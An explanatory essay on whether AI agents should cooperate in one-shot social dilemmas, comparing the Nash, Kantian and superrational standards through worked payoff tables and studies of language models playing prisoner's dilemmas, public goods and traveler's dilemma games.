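# Should AI agents cooperate in one-shot social dilemmas? The Nash, Kantian and superrational standards

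## One-shot social dilemmas and what it means to judge a choice in them

A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Cooperating means taking the action that is better for the group, and defecting means taking the one that is better for oneself, given what the others do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the psychologist Robyn Dawes set out this structure in 1980 for games with any number of players. It fits problems as different as clean air and arms races. A dilemma is one-shot if the players meet only once, so that no later round, reputation or punishment gives anyone a further reason to cooperate.

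Recent language models mostly defect in one-shot social dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) includes the reasoning of one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was told to maximize its total points against another player. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1; if only one player cooperated, the cooperator got 0 and the defector 3. The model wrote *p* for its own probability of cooperating and *q* for the other player's, and worked out that its expected score was 2*q* + 1 − *p*. Since it couldn't control *q*, and raising *p* would only lower its score, it set *p* to zero. It got 1 point, but mutual cooperation would have given each player 2.

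Readers will disagree about whether the model made a mistake by defecting. Some will see a system that reasoned its way to a result worse for everyone, much as Shirado (2025) describes AI reasoning as liable to become "trapped in individual rationality". Others will see the right answer to a textbook problem, since no other choice would have earned the model more. Both views appear in *CoopEval*, where Tewolde and colleagues call the defection of recent models a "safety concern" but also write that rational players "ought to defect" in this game unless some added mechanism or "meta-reasoning" changes it. Models can also be criticized for cooperating. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* covers tests by researchers in Oxford and London who thought OpenAI's models far too willing to cooperate.

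### The base game

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest social dilemma, with two players and two actions. The version below is the base game. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses the same four payoffs in repeated play.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
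|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for both players. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player has to know only their own payoffs to see this, and need not guess what the other will do or even assume that the other is rational.

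A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing their choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are not equilibria either, because the cooperator could move from 0 to 1. That leaves mutual defection, which is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0.

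A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one, since it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. No other outcome allows such a change. Leaving a lopsided outcome hurts the player who has 5, and leaving mutual cooperation hurts at least one player. Mutual defection is therefore both the game's only equilibrium and the only outcome that both players would agree to leave. The combined payoff also rises with the number of cooperators, from 2 with none to 5 with one and 6 with two.

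Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950 because they doubted that Nash equilibria were the natural solutions of games. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not settle into steady defection. John Nash replied that the result was not evidence about a single play, because a hundred rounds make one long game in which each move can influence the opponent's later moves. His objection also applies to much of the evidence on language models, which comes from repeated games.

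In some social dilemmas, only one of the players has a dominant action. Tewolde and colleagues also used a trust game, in which the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns or keep them. If the first player invests, each gets 10 when the second shares, but the first gets 0 and the second gets 20 when the second keeps everything. If the first player holds back, the first gets 6 and the second gets 2 when the second has chosen to share, and each gets 4 when the second has chosen to keep. A first player who expected sharing would do best to invest. But keeping strictly dominates sharing for the second player (20 against 10, or 4 against 2), and a first player who works this out will hold back. This takes one more step of reasoning than in the base game, and the outcome is just as bad, with each player getting 4 instead of 10.

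### Four players and a common pot

The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Suppose that each of four players holds 20 units and may put any number of them into a common pot, and that each unit in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, contributors and free-riders alike. A player who contributes *c* units ends with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions).

A player who puts one unit in the pot gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6. If players contribute either everything or nothing, the results are as follows.

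| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |

Contributing nothing strictly dominates. A player facing three contributors gets 44 by free-riding and 32 by joining them, while a player facing none gets 20 by free-riding and 8 by contributing alone. Free-riding yields 12 more in every case. Yet all four players would prefer the 32 each they get when everyone contributes to the 20 each they get when nobody does. Unlike in the base game, contributors can still gain when one player free-rides. Three contributors get 24 each, which is unfair when the free-rider gets 44 but still better than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. If only two players contribute, they get 16 each and are worse off than if nobody had.

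Researchers have graded the same behaviour in this game in opposite ways. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of a model play with 20 tokens each per round and a pot that doubled. They treated contributing zero as the "optimal strategy" and deducted marks for every token contributed. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 contributed more in later rounds, they noted that the group was better off but gave the model a lower score. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) used the share of its endowment that a model contributed as its "morality score". An agent that gave everything in every round would therefore get the lowest possible score in the first study and the highest in the second. Backmann and colleagues added moral stakes to most of their games, such as a signed contract between business partners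 to pool their earnings, but they applied the same score to a neutral version.

### What the numbers stand for

Much of this disagreement depends on what a payoff is. It may be the money or points a player receives, or it may be a measure of everything the player cares about, including, for some players, how the other player fares. *Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) separates the two by calling the rules and their material consequences a "game protocol" and using "game" only once the players' preferences are added.

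Players' preferences can change which game they are playing. Suppose the numbers in the base game are dollars, and a player values each dollar going to the other at *w* times a dollar of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3*w* to that player, cooperating alone 5*w*, defecting alone 5, and mutual defection 1 + *w*. Cooperating is better against a defector once *w* is above 1/4, and against a cooperator once *w* is above 2/3. A player who cares about the stranger's money as much as their own (*w* = 1) values the four outcomes at 6, 5, 5 and 2, so cooperation is strictly dominant and the dilemma disappears, even though the dollar payoffs are the same. At *w* = 1/2 the game is different again, because the player does best to cooperate with a defector and to defect against a cooperator.

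So cooperation in a laboratory does not by itself show that people fail to make best replies. Affonso reports that meta-analyses put human cooperation in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas at about 37 per cent. Some of those cooperators may have reasoned badly, and others may have wanted something besides money. Weibull makes this point with bargaining experiments in which one person offers a split of a sum and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. People who turn down a 90/10 split are making a mistake if money is all they want, but not if they would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer. He argues that such experiments refute a combination of assumptions about preferences, rationality and knowledge taken together, and that the assumption about preferences is often the weakest.

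Theorists who defend defection usually assume the complete reading. Tewolde and colleagues state that an agent's utility captures everything the agent cares about, and that without this assumption their games would not be actual dilemmas. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, go further and remark that defecting is the only thing to do in a "true" prisoner's dilemma. On the complete reading, concern for the other player gives no further reason to cooperate, because the payoffs already include it. It is less clear that the complete reading removes every reason to cooperate, since a player might accept that the payoffs are complete and still doubt that they should choose by holding the other player's action fixed.

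Critics of a model that defects may therefore think it should have cared about the other player, in which case they want it to play with different payoffs. Or they may accept its payoffs and still think cooperating was the better choice.

### Goals, decision procedures and outcomes

An AI agent that buys, bids or negotiates usually does so for a principal, the person or organisation it acts for, and the gains and losses fall on the principal. If the agent cooperates in the base game and the other side defects, the principal gets 0. Sourbut and colleagues model this as a delegation game, in which the agents and their principals have separate payoff tables over the same set of actions. Principals can do badly because an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, which they call a problem of control, or because the agents serve their principals faithfully but work badly together, which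 they call a problem of cooperation.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and individually competent, the principals can lose almost everything they stood to gain in a game's only equilibrium. This happens in a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 100, mutual cooperators get 99 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defection still strictly dominates, so two agents that each make the best reply for their principals will get them only 1 each.

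A verdict on a defecting agent may thus concern its goals, its decision procedure or the outcome for the group. Gemini's goal in the *CoopEval* transcript came from the prompt, so objecting to that goal means objecting to the instruction, or to a model that follows such an instruction without reservation. Backmann and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, so defection in their study is better evidence of what a model pursues when it isn't told what to pursue, although a model may well treat a description full of profits as an implicit instruction to maximize them.

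An agent's decision procedure is the rule by which it turns its goals and beliefs into a choice. Two agents with the same goals can have different decision procedures. The first might treat the other player's choice as fixed, while the second treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes how training shifted the opinion of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on this point. The game was a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, a player that reasons just as Kimi does. Before the training, Kimi never answered "yes" in 20 attempts when asked whether cooperating with the twin is irrational; afterwards it did so 18 times. But the new opinion was shallow. When asked whether the internet forum LessWrong, where most people favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour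 in that game, Kimi still never answered "yes".

Judging the outcome means comparing what the group got, such as 1 each, with what it could have had, such as 3 each. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* takes this view when it defines cooperation problems as situations in which rational agents fail to achieve mutually beneficial results. The agents in that definition are rational, and the failure is the group's.

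Good outcomes can come from poor reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts to the pot even when they cut the return to nothing, and concluded that it had not understood the rules. Its contributions in the ordinary game still helped the group. Poor outcomes can also occur when agents act as intended. Two agents that each do exactly what a principal wants can still end with a payoff of 1 each. An AI is misaligned if it acts on goals or rules that the people responsible for it, or those it acts for, would not endorse. The low score alone doesn't show that either agent is misaligned, so a critic would have to find fault with its goals or decision procedure.

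### The standards

Research on language models in games has mostly measured them against Nash equilibrium. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* criticises this habit, arguing that other solution concepts are just as meaningful. A choice is right under the Nash standard if it is a best reply to the other players' choices, held fixed. It is right under the Kantian standard if it is the one the chooser would want every player to make. It is right under the superrational standard if it turns out best assuming that others who reason alike will reach the same choice. A conditional cooperator cooperates only with those it has reason to think will cooperate.

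In the base game, a player using the Nash standard compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0. Kantian and superrational players both compare 3 with 1, but for different reasons, as *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) explains. A superrational player may be entirely selfish, and expects the choices to match because the same reasoning compels everyone. A Kantian player considers only matching choices, but doesn't have to predict that the others will match. A conditional cooperator cannot choose from the payoffs alone, because it first needs to know something about the other player.

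## The Nash standard and the case that defecting is correct

Under the Nash standard, a player holds the other players' choices fixed and picks the option with the highest payoff against them. A player who doesn't know what the other will do holds a probability fixed instead. If the other player in the base game cooperates with probability *p*, defecting has an expected payoff of 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, and cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is never less than 1, so the player doesn't need to know *p* to choose.

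Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, runs the same calculation on slightly different payoffs. He points out that individual maximization gives the answer here without any theory of how players reason about each other, which is true of few games.

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same whichever option the player picks. A player who took their own cooperation as a sign that the other would cooperate too would need a different probability for each option, and defecting might then come out worse. The superrational standard depends on this inference, but defenders of the Nash standard reject it because neither player's choice can affect the other's.

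### Binmore's argument from the meaning of the payoffs

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that the meaning of the payoffs implies that defecting is correct. In *Game Theory*, Binmore (2007) starts from the theory of revealed preference, in which a payoff only summarizes what a person would choose. A player called Alice has a larger payoff for defecting alone (5) than for mutual cooperation (3) because she would defect if she knew that the other player, Bob, had cooperated. She has a larger payoff for mutual defection (1) than for cooperating alone (0) because she would also defect if she knew that Bob had defected. Since she would defect in both cases, she will also defect when she doesn't know what Bob has done.

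Suppose Alice says she would rather cooperate with a cooperator. Then the payoffs in the table are wrong, because the 5 for defecting against a cooperator should be lower than the 3 for cooperating with one. Binmore argues that her preference doesn't undermine the case for defecting, because she isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma. Some critics object that this makes the case a tautology, and he replies that nobody would ignore 2 + 2 = 4 on those grounds. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis "trivial" and asks why scholars feel such a need to deny it.

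Experiments don't test this argument directly, because their payoffs are nearly always money. Binmore still takes them as evidence about what people do once they understand the game. He reports that inexperienced subjects cooperate a little more than half the time, and that only about 10 per cent still do so after about ten trials. But cooperation would also fall if people started out willing to cooperate and gave up after meeting defectors, so the decline doesn't show that anyone learned the dominance argument.

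Lehtinen, a philosopher, accepts Binmore's conclusion but rejects his argument for it. He argues that players choose actions, not outcomes, so their choices in a game cannot reveal how they rank all the outcomes. In an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth, but no choice open to him could show whether he prefers acceptance to refusal, because that is up to her. The payoffs must therefore come from imagined choices outside the game. But Alice does not know what Bob has done when she plays, and deciding with that knowledge is a different problem. If imagined choices were enough to settle how she should play, one could equally point out that she would choose 3 each from mutual cooperation over 1 each from mutual defection.

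On Lehtinen's account, Alice gets from the imagined choices to the real one by applying the principle that one should never choose a strictly dominated action. He finds this principle very compelling, and it is hard not to. But a player could accept every number in the table and still cooperate. That player would be violating a principle of choice, so defenders of defection would have to argue for the principle rather than dismiss the player as someone in a different game.

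### Sen on preference and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen attacked this way of defining preferences in *Rational Fools* (1977), thirty years before Binmore's book. If whatever people choose counts as what they prefer, and utility is just a number attached to the preference, then consistent people maximize their own utility by definition, whether they are egoists, altruists or class-conscious militants. Sen thought this hid the fact that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and that the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

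Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains Sen's distinction between two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. Your concern is sympathy if hearing of someone's torture makes you sick, and commitment if it leaves you feeling no worse but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sympathy changes how good an outcome is for the person who feels it, so it changes the payoffs in the base game, as concern for the other player's dollars did in the previous section. Commitment, in Sen's phrase, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A committed player may know they would be better off with 5 than with 3 and still refuse to exploit a cooperator.

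To account for such people, Sen proposed that they rank their own preference rankings. Someone who prefers lamb to vegetables may wish they preferred vegetables, and may order the vegetables for that reason. A player in the base game may likewise act as if mutual cooperation were their favourite outcome, although it isn't. Sen stressed, as Peacock notes in *Conclusion*, that if both players act on such a moral rule, both do better by their true preferences, getting 3 each instead of 1.

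Binmore replies, as Lehtinen reports, that the modeller should include both sympathy and commitment in the payoffs before the analysis begins. Binmore treats another of Sen's examples this way. A guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the only apple in a bowl of one, which looks inconsistent until one describes the second option as taking the last apple in polite company. In the base game, if the wrongness of exploiting a cooperator lowers the value of defecting alone from 5 to 2, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator (3 against 2), while defecting is still the best reply to a defector (1 against 0). If this holds for both players, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

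Redescribing the outcomes removes the inconsistency, but if a theorist may do this whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice will ever count as inconsistent. Lehtinen adds that nobody could redescribe the apples correctly without knowing about etiquette, and revealed preference was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Sen held that the evidence for commitment had to include introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

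The reply also does not answer Sen's later argument, in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), that a person can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even unselfish ones. If the payoffs are defined to include every such rule, "defecting is correct in the prisoner's dilemma" remains true, but it no longer helps someone facing outcomes of $5, $3, $1 and $0 decide what to do.

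Sen did not argue that reason requires cooperation. At the end of his essay, reproduced in Bayesian Heresy's *Rational Fools* (2007), he sees little merit in debating the proper definition of rationality, and he notes that many commitments are to groups such as a class or a community rather than to everyone. Unselfish goals don't guarantee an escape from the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a group who rationally pursue goals of any kind may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them rationally. Two charities devoted to different diseases could face the base game, with its payoffs counted in patients cured.

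The argument from payoffs applies best to a language model when the prompt includes a goal, as it did for Gemini. If the prompt doesn't include one, we first have to find out what the model's payoffs are, if it has any stable ones.

### What players must know to reach an equilibrium

Most games have no dominant action. In Chicken, two drivers approach each other in a street too narrow for both to pass at speed. Each does best to speed if the other slows and to slow if the other speeds, so neither can choose without some belief about the other. Binmore defends Nash equilibrium in such games by imagining a great book with instructions for how rational players should play every game. If the instructions were for both drivers to slow, each would know the other was going to slow, and would speed. For people to follow the book while knowing that everyone else followed it, its instructions would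 have to form an equilibrium. Binmore admits that this reasoning is circular, since Alice and Bob each play their part because the other does.

The book gives players knowledge of each other that real players may lack. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much knowledge is enough to produce a Nash equilibrium. They call a player rational if the player maximizes expected payoff given their beliefs. In the simple case they begin with, all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know what the others are choosing, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows almost at once from the definition, but the knowledge condition is strong, since players who choose at the same time don't usually know each other's choices.

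Their main results replace known choices with conjectures, the probabilities that a player assigns to what the others will do. Suppose each player in a two-player game knows both players' payoffs and conjectures, and knows that both are rational. Then the conjectures form an equilibrium. To see why, suppose Colin thinks Rowena may take some action. He knows that she is rational, and he knows her payoffs and what she expects of him, so that action must be a best reply to what she expects. The same is true of any action Rowena thinks Colin may take. Each conjecture therefore contains only best replies to the other.

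With three or more players, the requirements are stricter because two players may disagree about a third. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. But they also give examples in which the result fails when a condition is dropped.

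Defection is dominant in the base game, so the case for it doesn't depend on what a player expects the other to do. For other games, the theorems assume that the players already know each other's conjectures, and don't explain how two strangers in a one-shot game would come to know them. Binmore also defends equilibrium on the grounds that trial and error weeds out strategies with low payoffs, which is why the concept works for both fish and stockbrokers. That may explain where a population settles, but it gives little guidance to someone choosing once.

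### The traveler's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised a game in 1994 to put pressure on this kind of reasoning, and he describes it in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical antiques and asks each traveller to name a price without consulting the other. If the prices match, each traveller gets that amount. If they differ, the airline treats the lower price as the true one. It pays the traveller who named it 2 more than that price and the other traveller 2 less. Basu allowed prices from 2 to 100. Tewolde and colleagues use a version with prices from 2 to 5, which gives a traveller these payoffs:

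| Own price | Other names 2 | Other names 3 | Other names 4 | Other names 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

No single price is the best reply to every price the other traveller might name. The best reply to 5 is 4, the best reply to 4 is 3, and the best reply to 3 or 2 is 2. One action weakly dominates another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. Naming 4 weakly dominates naming 5, because the two tie against 2 and 3, and 4 pays more against 4 and 5. So a rational traveller has no reason to name 5. If both travellers know this, they can delete the last row and the last column. Now 3 weakly dominates 4, because the two tie against 2, and 3 pays more against 3 and 4, so the travellers can delete 4 as well. With only 2 and 3 left, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which 2 strictly dominates 3. Both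 travellers name 2 and get 2 each, though they would have got 5 each if both had named 5.

Defecting is the best choice in the base game whatever a player believes about the other, but whether naming 2 is best here depends on that belief. Suppose a traveller expects the other to name 5 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise. Naming 2 pays 2 + 2*q* on average and naming 4 pays 6*q*, so 4 is better once *q* is above one half. Each round of deletion also requires a further assumption, first that the other traveller is rational, then that the other knows the first is rational, and so on. Three rounds may be tolerable, but prices up to 100 require 98.

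The verdict is much more fragile with the longer range. A traveller who thinks every price from 2 to 100 equally likely does best to name 96 or 97, which pays about 49 on average, while naming 2 pays about 4. In the version with four prices, a traveller who thinks all four equally likely does best to name 2, which pays 3.5 on average, against 3.25 for naming 3. A language model that names 2 in the small version may therefore be making a sensible bet without a long chain of reasoning.

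Even game theorists mostly don't name 2 in the full version. Becker, Carter and Naeve had 51 members of the Game Theory Society play it against one another for a cash prize. As Basu recounts in Scientific American, 45 of them submitted a single number. Three chose 2, 23 chose between 95 and 99, and ten chose 100. The winner averaged $85 a game. Naming 2 can never pay more than $4, so it was a terrible reply to what the others did, and the Nash standard requires a best reply. The high numbers are evidence against the assumption that everyone is rational and everyone knows it, but much weaker evidence against the best-reply test itself.

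The size of the reward and penalty also affects what people choose, although the formal argument doesn't depend on it. Capra and colleagues let students name prices from 80 to 200 cents. The equilibrium was 80 cents in both cases, but the average price was 180 cents when the reward and penalty were 5 cents, and 120 cents when they were 80 cents.

Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018), in *On Rationality in the Traveler’s Dilemma*, review attempts to explain naming high prices as rational and find that all of them weaken each player's belief in the other's rationality. They doubt that this explains why experts name high prices against other experts. They propose ruling out choices like naming 2, which always leads to an outcome that both players could improve on. In the small version, it leads to 2 each or to 4 and 0, and both travellers would prefer 5 each. Defecting in the base game is different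 because it can yield 5, the highest payoff in the table. However, the proposed rule doesn't single out another price for the travellers, and when Moro and colleagues combine it with the usual deletions, no price is left.

Basu is in a similar position. He would name something like 95 himself and sees a "meta-rationality" in ignoring the argument for going lower, but he concedes the idea is hard to formalize. He predicted, in answer to a reader in Scientific American, that theorists would eventually give up the assumption that rationality is common knowledge.

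### Several equilibria, bad equilibria and changing the game

Some games have more than one equilibrium, and the Nash standard gives no reason to prefer one to another. If everyone drives on the left, driving on the left is a best reply, and the same is true of the right. Aumann and Brandenburger use a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose one action, 1 each if both choose the other, and nothing if they differ. In one of the situations they describe, both players are rational, each knows what the other will do, and they end up with 1 each. Neither has made a mistake by the Nash standard, because a player who switched alone would get nothing.

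An equilibrium meets the Nash standard even if it is bad for everyone. Mutual defection meets it in the base game, and so do zero contributions from all four players in the public goods game. A critic who objects to these results needs another measure, such as whether a Pareto improvement was available.

Binmore would say that this asks the wrong thing of a theory of choice. The prisoner's dilemma, he writes in *Game Theory*, is as unfavorable to cooperation as a game can be, and humans would not have become social animals if their lives had mostly looked like it. He sees no more need to explain away defection than to explain why people drown when thrown into Lake Michigan with their feet in concrete. *Why do people cooperate?* (Binmore 2006) defends the view that rational cooperation doesn't require people to be nice. On this view, the remedy is to change the game rather than the players.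 In the base game, a fine of 2.5 for defecting would be enough. Defecting would then yield 2.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 against a defector, so cooperating, which yields 3 and 0, would strictly dominate.

Tewolde and colleagues take the same approach to AI agents. They prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support an equilibrium that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. They prefer these mechanisms to prompting or training models to be prosocial, partly because those methods rely on users and developers who want ethical agents. This is good advice for anyone designing a marketplace for agents, provided somebody can levy the fine or enforce the contract. Two agents that meet once, with no such arrangement, are still in the original game, and by the Nash standard both should defect.

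## The Kantian standard and the action one would want everyone to take

The economist John Roemer thinks that players in a social dilemma can do better even without fines, contracts or concern for each other. *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2019) proposes that each player ask, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" In the base game, a player who asks this compares only the payoff of 3 when both cooperate with the payoff of 1 when both defect, and so cooperates.

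Roemer's player still answers the question selfishly. The player wants both to cooperate because it brings that player 3, and the other player's 3 doesn't count. For this reason, Roemer separates cooperation from altruism. Two people may build a house together because neither could get decent shelter alone, even if neither cares about the other. He also thinks people feel altruism mainly towards family and close friends but will cooperate with a much wider circle.

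A game is symmetric if all players have the same options and would swap payoffs if they swapped choices. In a symmetric game, an action is a simple Kantian equilibrium if each player gets at least as much when everyone takes it as when everyone takes any other action. In the public goods game with four players, the simple Kantian equilibrium is to contribute everything. In the traveler's dilemma, it is to name the highest price allowed. A Kantian player can choose this price without forming beliefs about the other player's beliefs.

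### Two people fishing one lake

Suppose two people fish the same lake, and the more they fish in total, the less each hour brings in. A person who puts in effort *e* earns *e*(12 − *E*), where *E* is their combined effort. (The same formula describes two firms choosing how much to produce, but there, producing less harms their customers.) If the other person's effort is *f*, the best reply is (12 − *f*)/2. Efforts of 4 and 4 are the only pair in which each is a best reply to the other, and each person then earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16.

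A Kantian considers only equal efforts, so the total is 2*e* and each person's payoff is *e*(12 − 2*e*). This is highest at an effort of 3, where each person earns 3 × 6 = 18. Someone who makes a best reply ignores how much their extra effort reduces the other person's catch. The Kantian doesn't care about the other person's loss either, but imagines both of them fishing more, and so takes into account how much the other person's extra effort would reduce the Kantian's own catch.

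A Kantian who meets a best-replier earns less than the best-replier does. The best reply to the Kantian's effort of 3 is 4.5, so the best-replier earns 4.5 × (12 − 7.5) = 20.25 and the Kantian earns 3 × (12 − 7.5) = 13.5. The table gives the earnings for each pairing, assuming best-repliers know whom they face.

| | Meets a Kantian | Meets a best-replier |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian earns | 18 | 13.5 |
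| Best-replier earns | 20.25 | 16 |

These payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma. A best-replier gets a higher payoff than a Kantian would, whether the other player is a Kantian (20.25 rather than 18) or a best-replier (16 rather than 13.5), yet two Kantians do better than two best-repliers. Anyone using the Nash standard to choose a decision procedure for this lake would therefore not choose the Kantian one.

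### The efficiency theorem

Roemer's main result covers strictly monotone games. A game is strictly monotone if every player always gains when another player does more, as with contributions to a common pot, or if every player always loses, as with fishing. Roemer (2018) states that every Kantian equilibrium of such a game is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The theorem covers the simple version of Kantian equilibrium and two others that allow for unequal players.

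The lake example shows how the proof works. Suppose some other pair of efforts left neither person with less than 18 and gave one of them more. The two efforts can't be equal, because no common effort gives each person more than 18. So one person is fishing less than the other. If the person fishing more cuts back to match, the other person gains and must now earn more than 18. But both are now making the same effort, which can't give either of them more than 18, so no such pair exists. The same argument works with more players if everyone is cut to the lowest effort or, in games where others' efforts help, raised to the highest.

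The theorem does not cover games in which no Kantian equilibrium exists. It also compares only outcomes that the game's rules allow, such as those in which each person keeps their own catch. For fishing, Roemer proves the stronger result that no scheme for sharing out the fish would be a Pareto improvement either.

Players can sometimes do better by randomizing. Suppose a lone defector in the base game got 7 instead of 5. Mutual cooperation would still be the best common action, at 3 each. But if each player cooperated with probability 5/6, they would average about 3.08 each, because their payoffs total 7 when only one defects and 6 when both cooperate. Roemer lets players randomize, so his Kantians would defect one time in six in this game. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) builds a learning algorithm on Roemer's idea but restricts players to definite actions, and notes that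 the theorem then guarantees efficiency only among those. In the base game, cooperating for certain is best even if players can randomize.

### Players who differ

A simple Kantian equilibrium exists only if the players agree on the best common action. A strong fisher and a weak one would usually disagree about how much everyone should fish, and then no such equilibrium exists. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, had already dealt with such cases by changing what the players imagine. They start from everyone's current efforts, which may differ, and imagine multiplying them all by the same factor. The efforts form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would prefer any such change. Someone tempted to fish 5 per cent longer has to ask whether they would like everyone to fish 5 per cent longer.

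In an additive Kantian equilibrium, no player would like to raise or lower everyone's effort by the same amount. A hunter who would like a two-hour nap has to ask whether he would want the whole party to take one. Which version a group needs depends on how it divides what it produces. If fishers each keep their own catch, the multiplicative version leads to an outcome where no redistribution could make everyone better off, provided that everyone fishes. This condition is needed because zero effort by all also passes the multiplicative test, since any multiple of zero is zero. If hunters share the catch equally, they need the additive version. Roemer thinks many people do ask the simple question, but he doesn't claim that they naturally think in these more complicated ways, which he offers as advice to groups that want to cooperate.

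The two versions can give different answers. On the lake with two people, the additive version allows only efforts of 3 and 3. The multiplicative version allows any pair that adds up to 6, including 5 and 1, which earn 30 and 6. The person earning 6 would not want to scale both efforts up or down, because any other common factor would earn them less. This outcome is Pareto efficient, but it is not a Pareto improvement on the Nash equilibrium, where that person would have earned 16.

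*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows how this affects rich and poor. Two people divide their money between private spending and a public good that both enjoy, and each ranks outcomes by the size of the public good multiplied by the amount they keep. Suppose the poorer person starts with 12 and the richer with 18. The first row below is the Nash equilibrium. In the second, they scale their contributions. In the third, they scale what they keep, and end up keeping equal amounts.

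| | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Public good | Poorer's score | Richer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies | 2 | 8 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaling contributions | 6 | 9 | 15 | 90 | 135 |
| Scaling private spending | 4.5 | 10.5 | 15 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

When they scale contributions, each person gives half of what they have, and the poorer one is worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos prove that this happens in their model whenever the richer person has more than 1.25 times as much as the poorer. If the gap is only slightly above that, the richer person can prevent this by first giving the poorer one some money, and will still be better off. The two also disagree about what to scale, because the richer one prefers the second row and the poorer one the third.

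### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, put the Kantian question into a player's preferences. Their homo moralis values an outcome at

(1 − *k*) × (actual payoff) + *k* × (payoff if the other player did the same).

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the player's degree of morality. At *k* = 0 the player is purely selfish, and at *k* = 1 the player cares only about what would happen if both acted alike. The formula gives these values in the base game.

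| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3*k* |
| Defect | 5 − 4*k* | 1 |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator if *k* is above 1/2, and to a defector if *k* is above 1/3. The thresholds differ because defecting earns 2 extra points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the moral part of the formula gives cooperation a 2-point advantage in both cases. A player with *k* between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the opposite of what a conditional cooperator does.

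The thresholds change if players can randomize, because homo moralis then imagines the other player randomizing in the same way. Two players with the same *k* both defect for certain if *k* is at most 1/4, and both cooperate for certain if *k* is at least 2/3. Between those values, their probability of cooperating rises with *k* and reaches 2/3 at *k* = 1/2.

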